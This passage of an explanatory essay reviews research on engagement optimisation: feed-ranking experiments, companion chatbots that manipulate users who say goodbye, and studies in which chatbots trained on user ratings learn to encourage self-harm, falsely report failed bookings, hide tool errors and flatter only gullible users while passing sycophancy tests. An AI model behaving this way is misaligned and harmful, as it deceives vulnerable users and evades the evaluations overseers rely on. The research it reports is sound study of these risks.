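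Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. From the 20 or so tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, and it left readers happier. However, it did this mainly by dropping tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that agrees with them more, though in a further test, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided this increase in agreement.

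The selection was drawn from only 20 tweets, about half of them picked for engagement, so it may have lacked civil tweets from opponents that users would have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, so the figures may not hold for everyone on the platform.

### Why opinions move less than content

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched off the ranking algorithm for some Facebook and Instagram users to test whether it made people more hostile to their political opponents, as it might if it showed them angrier politics. Bocconi University reports that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. According to Milli and colleagues, the 2020 researchers measured hostility between the parties from two weeks to three months after the experiment began and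 found no significant change. Another experiment from the same election found that reshared posts increased the political news in people's feeds but did not detectably affect their opinions.

A later experiment did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more, and their opinions grew more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Neither group detectably changed its party allegiance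 or its hostility to the other side.

The algorithm seems to have caused this asymmetry by changing whom people followed. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm promoted posts by conservatives and activists and demoted traditional news outlets. Users began to follow conservative activists and, according to the University of St.Gallen, kept following them after the researchers switched the algorithm off. The chronological feed then showed users many of the same accounts.

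This could also explain the 2020 results. People who had used a ranked feed for years had probably found some of the accounts they followed through it, so switching it off for a few months would not have undone all its effects. The Twitter audit may also underestimate the algorithm's influence, because its chronological feed included posts from accounts that the algorithm had helped users find. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

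The two kinds of study also measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about the other side immediately after each tweet, and that irritation may have faded by the time people answer a survey about politics in general. Party loyalty is probably slower to change than an opinion about a current investigation, as the University of St.Gallen suggests. When an experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people, politicians and journalists still write for everyone else's feeds. If ranking has made public argument angrier over many years, it will already have affected both groups in the experiment.

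A large change in content can therefore accompany a small change in attitudes. But the X experiment is evidence that feeds can sometimes change what people think, since some opinions shifted within seven weeks.

The X experiment does not show that the algorithm had learned to change users' attitudes. The algorithm may have promoted conservative posts because users engaged with them more, or because someone at the company adjusted the ranking to favour them. An experiment that compares whole feeds cannot distinguish between these explanations. The 2020 experiments provide even less evidence on this question, because they found no change in attitudes.

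Northwestern University (2026) compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a feed that researchers had designed to be less extreme by giving less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Over two months, the redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This suggests that people do not need toxic posts to enjoy a feed, but a company that counts only minutes or replies could still prefer the engagement-based one.

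### When the user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, whereas scrolling through a feed gives no clear sign of when the user has had enough. Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that he chose to study goodbyes because they clearly show that the user wants to leave. In terms of the two-selves model, the goodbye comes from the reflective self, and the chatbot's reply reaches the impulsive self.

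De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. They did so in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12 per cent of those with two newer ones. Among the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

The researchers then tested six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye from a prepared list, and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged which replies were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced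 none, so the average across all six is 31 per cent.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding them back. A few ignored the goodbye.

To find out whether these replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot answered each person's goodbye with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and the person could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

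| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Promises "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

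Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, though even the most effective one added less than a minute and a half. De Freitas and colleagues summarise the effect as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but that figure is large because people who received the neutral reply hardly wrote anything.

People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, or because several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, though one asked, "Are you threatening me?" An engagement metric based on the number of messages would count these messages as successes.

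A further experiment with 1,160 people tested the chatbot's promise of one more thing after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. The promise worked equally well after both, so the chatbot did not need to build a relationship first. People who received it were more curious than those who received a neutral reply, but no more likely to think continuing would be fun.

The backlash depended heavily on the tactic. People who read that the chatbot had grabbed the user or begged him to stay were much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The promise of one more thing, which kept people talking longest, did not detectably increase any of these responses, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to identify manipulation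 would probably miss the most effective kind.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the measurements of continued chatting, because people were imagining an app rather than deciding whether to keep one. The participants who did chat said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so they may have been easier to keep talking than people who actually needed to leave. Each person also encountered the tactic only once, and users who encounter it every night may learn to ignore it or eventually stop using the app.

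The experiments show that the tactics work, and the test of the apps shows that companion chatbots use them, but neither shows how the chatbots came to use them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the cause was optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. Some of the apps also let users create characters, and the researchers tested popular ones. A reply that begs the user to stay might therefore come from a character that another user wrote to be clingy and that reached more people through the app's lists of popular characters.

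Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without using these tactics. But it differs from the other apps in purpose as well as in how it makes money, so the comparison does not prove that commercial pressure led the others to use them.

An optimiser could find such tactics quickly. By the sample-size rule from Kohavi and colleagues, an app that counted messages after a goodbye would need about ten users per version to detect the advantage of promising one more thing, and about 90 to detect that of the weakest of the five tactics. If the app also penalised replies that made people want to quit, it would drop the grabbing and begging but still promise one more thing. That tactic resembles the health newsletter's most successful ending, which promised more tomorrow.

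### What 334 Reddit entries can establish

Some people describe a more serious loss of control than a minute's delay in leaving. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". They collected 794 posts and comments and analysed the 334 in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots.

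The entries showed three patterns. In 125, people had become absorbed in fictional worlds, in 86 they had become attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner, and in 13 they described compulsively asking questions. The remaining entries had too little information to classify. People mentioned symptoms in 197 entries, including preoccupation with the chatbot in 109, conflict with work, study or other parts of life in 63, and failed attempts to cut down in 45.

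Shen and colleagues attribute much of the appeal to what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. People also mentioned features such as customisable characters, instant replies and the chatbot's constant agreement.

In the entries, people describe neglecting schoolwork and relationships. This partly answers critics of the idea of chatbot addiction, who argue that there is too little evidence of real harm or impairment. The entries also raise a problem for the two-selves model. One person reported deleting the app and downloading it again every time, which is hard to reconcile with a reflective self that controls whether to open it. For someone like this, even a return visit is weak evidence of what he wants on reflection.

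Posts that people chose to write, and that researchers found by searching for addiction, cannot show how common addiction is. Of the entries with symptoms, 55 per cent describe preoccupation, but this figure cannot be used to estimate the share of chatbot users who are preoccupied. People who use the same apps happily had no reason to appear in the sample, and no clinician examined the people who posted.

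The entries cannot establish causes either. Loneliness came up in 23 of the entries about attachment to a companion, and it may have led people to chatbots, resulted from using them, or both. To link a feature such as constant agreement to addiction, researchers would need to compare users of chatbots with and without that feature. Everyone in this sample reported a problem, so the study shows at most an association that users perceived.

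In the University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, goes further and says that deliberate design decisions by some companies are contributing to addiction. The best support for this is a message that Character.ai shows people who try to delete their accounts, warning that they will lose "the love that we shared", along with their chats and memories. The message is fixed text, so somebody at the company presumably wrote or approved it. It is the clearest example in any of these studies of a designer choosing an emotional tactic, although nobody has shown how many people it persuades to stay.

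Constant agreement is weaker evidence of a deliberate decision, because training can produce it without anyone asking for it, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

The university also reports that building real-world relationships helped people who had become attached to chatbots more than anything else did. This finding is based on four entries, all from people who said it had helped. The sample cannot show how many others tried it without success and never wrote about it.

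## What language models learn when trained for audience approval

A chatbot that constantly agrees with its users may have learned to do so from their ratings. This habit is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement.

Companies have good reasons to train chatbots on user ratings. These ratings come from the person who asked the question, and they are free, while paid annotators are expensive. But training on them also gives the chatbot an incentive to influence that person's mood and beliefs to get a better rating.

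In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied how chatbots behave when trained for users' approval. They used language models to simulate the users, because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's reactions would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

### Training on simulated ratings

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Williams and colleagues put it through the following cycle:

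1. The chatbot holds thousands of conversations, each starting from a different situation that another language model has written.
2. A simulated user rates each conversation, and the researchers keep the best and worst sixteenth.
3. They label the best conversations thumbs-up and the worst thumbs-down. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like the first group and less likely to write replies like the second.
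4. The updated chatbot goes back to the first step.

In the first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning a chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. The table shows what the chatbot learned in each of four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels a strong urge to do something harmful | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
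| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool has failed | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks for the chatbot's political views | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

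In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived a heroin overdose asked whether to take a small dose before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea. In an advice conversation, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of his medication would probably make little difference.

Before this training, the chatbot had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. It learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the method relies on random variation between replies rather than a deliberate search for new tactics. If more encouraging replies get slightly better ratings, each round makes the chatbot a little more encouraging than the round before.

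The chatbot influences users differently in these settings. In therapy talk and politics, users already want agreement, and the chatbot learns to supply it. In the advice setting, the user is undecided, and the chatbot gets better ratings later in the conversation if it persuades him to do the harmful thing. This is steering, like the newsletter agent's decision to make calm readers anxious. In the booking setting, the chatbot takes advantage of an error message that the user cannot see. A log of ratings alone would show satisfied users in every case.

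The researchers decided what the simulated users would enjoy. In the advice setting, for example, the harmful action always gave the simulated user a good experience, at least for the rest of the conversation. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot learns if people react this way, but not how often they do.

Williams and colleagues also gave trained models a private scratchpad to reason in before replying. Some of the notes were consistent with deliberate manipulation. Much more often, they contained motivated reasoning that concluded the rewarded reply was right. An investigator reading a chatbot's notes for evidence of intent might therefore find a seemingly sincere argument for a harmful reply, such as one that encourages heroin use.

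### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone would thank a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only 2 per cent of users gameable. They also gave the chatbot notes about each user, like those a commercial chatbot keeps in its memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible and the others as independent.

The chatbot learned to behave badly with the gameable users and appropriately with everyone else. In one test, it received the same message from two versions of a chef called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife. It praised the independent Mateo for admitting the harm he was doing and offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

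Gameable users are rare, but this makes little difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose ordinary users rate an honest reply 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 2, while gameable users rate the honest reply 3 and the flattering one 9.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Flatters everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
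| Flatters only gameable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

If the chatbot could not tell users apart, it would get the best ratings by being honest with everyone. Once it can, it can raise its average rating by flattering only the gameable users, because its ratings from the others don't fall. The gain shrinks as the gameable minority shrinks, but the average still rises. The company would see an increase of only 0.12 points, which looks like an ordinary small improvement.

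The chatbot needs to recognise gameable users reliably. In this example, it gains 6 points by flattering a gameable user and loses 6 by flattering an ordinary one, so flattery raises its expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When 98 per cent of users are ordinary, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among ordinary ones to meet that condition. A note that accurately calls the user gullible is stronger evidence than this.

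Williams and colleagues found that chatbots could also learn to target users from subtler clues, such as small differences in the opening message, although some of these clues made the users harder to tell apart. But half the users in those experiments were gameable, so by the reasoning in the example, any clue better than chance would have been worth using. The results do not show that a chatbot could pick out a 2 per cent minority from such faint clues.

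Training a chatbot on its users' own ratings carries a particular danger that it will learn to target individuals. If the chatbot has a memory, it has a good deal of information about the person rating its reply, and it can learn to tailor the reply to that person. A model trained on paid annotators' ratings usually has no such information, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general.

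Williams and colleagues defend the assumption that some real users are gameable. People may like having their opinions confirmed, or give a rating before the consequences of bad advice appear. They may not know what the chatbot did, as in the booking setting, and a few may reward harmful replies on purpose. The assumption is plausible, and on a service with a million users, 2 per cent would be 20,000 people. But the share of gameable users on any real service could be higher or much lower.

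### Why standard scores barely moved

The researchers gave the trained chatbots two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
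| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests picked up some of the change in the therapy and politics chatbots, which had learned to agree with everyone. The booking chatbot, which had learned to lie about reservations, scored exactly the same as before, and the advice chatbot appeared to have improved.

The version that targeted 2 per cent of users also scored about the same as the original. This is expected, because the test questions come without notes about a gullible user, so the chatbot answers them as it would answer an ordinary person. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular signal. An attacker usually plants a backdoor, but this one arose from training on ratings. Someone who knew which users to imitate or inspected the training conversations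 might find it, but outsiders rarely have access to those conversations.

### Safety examples and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding standard examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. But it did improve the test results. The therapy chatbot's scores fell to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, all better than before any training on ratings, although it still encouraged users' harmful urges.

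They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter they tried was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about reservations, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles might be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the filtered chatbot did not mention the failure. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a short film or a trailer first. In one respect this is worse than a false confirmation, because a user who decides not to book has no missing ticket to alert him that he was misled.

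In booking and advice, the filter failed because it missed much of the harmful behaviour. In therapy talk and politics, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to write harmful replies from the borderline conversations that remained. A plausible explanation is that the more encouraging of two acceptable replies tended to get the better rating, and the chatbot became more encouraging than any of its training examples.

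The later paper *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that safety training can reduce or increase harmful misalignment, depending on how researchers design the simulated environment. It also found that gameable users who wanted encouragement gave lower ratings to replies that hedged or deflected and preferred replies that asked questions. A chatbot trained on such ratings could therefore become both more attentive and more harmful.

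### Competing for simulated customers

The users in these experiments judged one chatbot at a time, but in a market, a message has to beat a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether such competition makes language models less honest. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

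GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas. Each persona read two messages about the same product, candidate or story, explained what it thought of them, and chose one. El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whichever message the majority chose. Text feedback also trains it to predict what the personas said about both messages.

The paper's abstract reports a "7.5% engagement boost" on social media, along with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The first figure means that the trained Qwen model's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, 7.5 points above an even split. It is not an increase in likes or clicks, since there was no platform on which posts could receive them.

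The second figure is a relative increase on a small base. The table shows the percentage of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged for harmful content.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen, imitation only | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before | Llama, imitation only | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
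| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

After training for audience approval, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. One of these posts said that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the news article said at least 78. Llama's share fell from 7.78 per cent to 6.64 or 5.53, depending on the training method, even though its posts also won more audience approval.

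The other increases are much smaller. If each percentage comes from 1,024 messages, none of these increases would be statistically significant on its own. Together they are harder to dismiss as chance, because harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. El and Zou ran the checker three times and got fairly consistent results for most harms, but this does not show how much the figures would change if they trained the models again. The checker also missed four of the ten posts that people had judged to encourage unsafe behaviour.

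The abstract also pairs some figures from different training runs. It reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is for the Llama model that learned only by imitation, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent is for the Llama model with text feedback, whose advantage in sales was 5.9 points. Similarly, the abstract's gain in vote share comes from Llama, but the rises in disinformation and populism reported with it come from Qwen.

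El and Zou checked one of their results with real people. Participants compared product descriptions from Llama before and after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. This is good evidence that training with simulated customers made the model's pitches more appealing, but the test covered only sales and did not measure actual purchases.

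It also does not show that people preferred the pitches because they were deceptive. The checker found misrepresentation in only 2.6 per cent of the trained Llama model's pitches. Even if those pitches had won every comparison, they would explain at most 1.3 points of the model's 5.9-point advantage. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, and the false claims may have been a by-product. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

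The harms also depended on who was in the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas that had an age, sex, income and education but no biography. The models again learned to win, and misrepresentation rose by an average of 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6 per cent. El and Zou suggest that some kinds of rhetoric work by appealing to a person's worldview and experiences, which a demographic profile leaves out.

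### Can a language model stand in for an audience?

Both sets of experiments depend on simulated people approving of roughly what real people approve of. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real approval in *Too Good to Be Real?*, using 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. A popular question brings votes to all its answers, so they ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. They then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level.

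When the models wrote for higher engagement, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations, but the real answers that got more votes tended to be more emotional and more strikingly phrased, with slightly less explicit reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a simple predictor on the model-written answers. It ranked other model-written answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted and intended levels. On real answers the correlation was −0.07, and it identified the most popular of four answers 25 per cent of the time, the same as chance. Language models asked to rank the real answers directly did little better. DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Llama had average correlations at or below zero, and Claude's was only 0.18.

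El and Zou's personas had an easier task in some ways, since they only had to choose between two messages. Real people also agreed with the simulation about sales. Still, Zhang and colleagues give reason to doubt that the election and social media results would transfer to real audiences. The simulation could err in either direction. Real readers may notice an invented death toll that a persona accepts, as El and Zou acknowledge. But if simulated readers overvalue careful reasoning, they will reward emotional posts less than real readers do, and a model trained on real votes might learn emotional tactics that the simulation would not reveal.

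The votes are imperfect evidence too, because they show which features accompany engagement but not which ones cause it. People may also vote for one kind of answer and spend longer reading another. Zhang and colleagues also asked 100 people to compare AI-written answers with real ones. Participants preferred the AI's answers about 60 per cent of the time, but judged the real answer more human in 93 per cent of comparisons. People's choices between two texts in a study may differ from what they respond to on a platform, so El and Zou's human check should also be treated with caution.

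Giving a model a specific person to imitate does not solve the problem. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compared simulated and real responses to surveys about misinformation. In an American survey on climate change, GPT-5.1's answers correlated at only 0.26 with people's actual belief in false claims, and at 0.17 with their willingness to share them. *Rushes* (2026) recorded the choices that volunteers from Microsoft's Xbox testing programme made in interactive stories. Leading language models predicted these choices less well than a simple model based on each person's earlier choices.

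Machines can still predict engagement. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), a Portuguese language model predicted the popularity of comments with 88 per cent accuracy. The researchers also trained a text generator on the most-liked comments, and its output had a predicted engagement score of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for a generator trained on random comments. No viewers saw the generated comments, so the scores are only estimates based on their similarity to real ones. But a company with records of what people clicked on does not need simulated users, so their weaknesses do little to limit what it could learn.

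Williams and colleagues' argument depends less on typical users, because it requires only that some people reward harmful replies and that the chatbot can recognise those people. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found similar effects with human annotators in lower-stakes tasks. In that study, models learned to convince people that wrong answers were correct.

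### The GPT-4o update

Williams and colleagues say that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to seriously harm themselves or others occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They think the training may have contributed. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only a few cases and companion apps may attract vulnerable users however they are trained.

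OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is better documented. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that the chatbot was behaving badly. Engineers changed its written instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes. Others involved memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In the company's early assessment, the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

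An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the frank reply, but adding user ratings at equal weight favours the flattering one by 15 to 13. The flattering reply wins whenever ratings have more than half the weight of the primary signal, even though the primary signal itself is unchanged.

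OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the experiments, but it does not establish how much the ratings contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train the same model without the ratings and compare the two versions. Its published account includes no such comparison.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a chatbot that was too eager to please well-meaning ones. The A/B tests were favourable, and the only evidence against them was the expert testers' sense that something was off. OpenAI released the update and later said that decision was wrong.

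The A/B test could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured success partly by the same kind of rating that the model had learned to get. A more flattering chatbot would score higher in both training and the test.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions early and comment on them, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

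A sycophancy test would probably have caught this update, which flattered people so widely that the problem was obvious within two days. Such a test might not catch a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained on a user population in which 2 per cent were gameable, because that chatbot scored almost the same as the original model on sycophancy tests. The expert testers might miss it too, unless they resembled the users it had learned to target.

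OpenAI said in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could discourage some of the behaviour seen in the experiments, such as inventing a restaurant booking, which pleases the user only until he arrives at the restaurant. But it would not help the user who decided against the film festival, and a longer horizon also gives a system more time to benefit from changing what its users want.

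In the same statement, OpenAI promised more personalisation, to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Someone who dislikes flattery could use this to ask for blunter answers. But personalisation can also make sycophancy worse. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user did so in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the experiment with two versions of Mateo, the chatbot could tell which one to flatter only from the notes about him.

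## Tests for manipulation in a running system

Williams and colleagues had created their chatbot's users and could read every conversation, so they could see that it flattered the gullible ones. Someone who suspects a commercial chatbot or newsletter of manipulation has only the company's records, a sample of messages, or their own account. Several tests are possible, but they require different access and provide evidence of different things.

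### Classifiers for manipulative wording

The easiest test is to have a program read the messages. Jiang, Li and colleagues tried this on customer-service chatbots in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026). In one of their examples, an airline's customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. A language model with no sales target recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When given hidden instructions from the airline to promote the voucher, the model promoted it and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

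The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 language models in 540 everyday situations. Two other models recorded whether each reply pushed the company's preferred option and whether it used the customer's situation to persuade them. The researchers then trained small classifiers to tell exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk. On test sets with equal numbers of each, the best classifier was right 79 per cent of the time when it read only the reply and 83 per cent when it also read the customer's message. General-purpose language models without this training averaged 62 per cent at most.

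The customer's message helps because the same reply can exploit one person and not another. Jiang and colleagues replaced the sentence about the customer's situation with its opposite and found 4,226 replies whose label changed. A classifier that saw only the reply could do no better than chance on these, but one that also saw the message was right 96 per cent of the time. The newsletter's alarming last line is similarly hard to judge from its wording alone, since an honest leaflet might also warn that some headaches are the first sign of something serious.

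The classifiers were less reliable with the customers who most needed protection. On replies from the open-source models, the best one missed 15 to 29 per cent of exploitative pushes aimed at customers who had disclosed a vulnerability, compared with 8 to 16 per cent for customers who had said the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a reply that comforts an anxious customer shares most of its words with one that exploits the anxiety. The classifiers also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

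A classifier is hard to train when people disagree about the right labels. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two of the researchers labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them. The researchers gave up on the classifier and took the labels from the manipulative agent's plans, which a company's chatbot would not normally provide.

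A classifier cannot detect an omission if it sees only the text. When the filtered booking chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring, nothing in its reply showed that the booking tool had failed.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, and a classifier catches 80 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the innocent ones. It flags 160 of the 200 manipulative conversations and 490 of the 9,800 innocent ones, so only about one flag in four is right. In general, if π is the share of conversations that are manipulative, s the share of those that the classifier catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

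share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Even if the classifier caught all 200 manipulative conversations, more than two-thirds of its flags would still be wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent would help much more, because it would leave only 49 false alarms, and about three flags in four would be right. Jiang and colleagues tested their classifiers on a mixture in which 9.1 per cent of replies were exploitative pushes. Averaged over different levels of strictness, about two-thirds of the flags were right, but this share would fall if exploitation were rarer.

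A company could have people read the 650 flagged conversations, which is easier than reading all 10,000. But it would still miss 40 manipulative conversations, and the readers might disagree about the ones they read.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to how common manipulation is. If the false-alarm rate were 6.5 per cent instead of 5, a chatbot that never manipulated anyone would produce about 650 flags too. An auditor would therefore have to know the chatbot's own false-alarm rate very precisely.

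Classifiers are better suited to comparing two versions of the same system. If an update doubled the share of manipulative conversations to 4 per cent, flags would rise from 650 to 800, an increase too large to be due to chance. This comparison works only if the false-alarm rate stays the same. An update that made the chatbot warmer might raise that rate, since the classifier could flag comfort as exploitation.

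### Google DeepMind's evaluation

A manipulative phrase may also fail to influence anyone. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore measured how often a model used manipulative cues separately from whether it changed people's minds. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

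Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In one version, the model had a hidden goal of persuading them and was told not to deceive them or make things up. In the other, it was also told to use manipulative cues.

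Participants then gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their payment to a campaign group. The group was fictitious, but participants did not know this until afterwards.

Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt those around them, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The table shows the results for public policy. It counts people as changing sides if they began on the opposite side from the cards or the model and crossed the midpoint of the scale. It counts them as strengthening their view if they already leaned the same way, or were neutral, and moved at least halfway towards full agreement.

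| Public policy | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal, instructions to manipulate |
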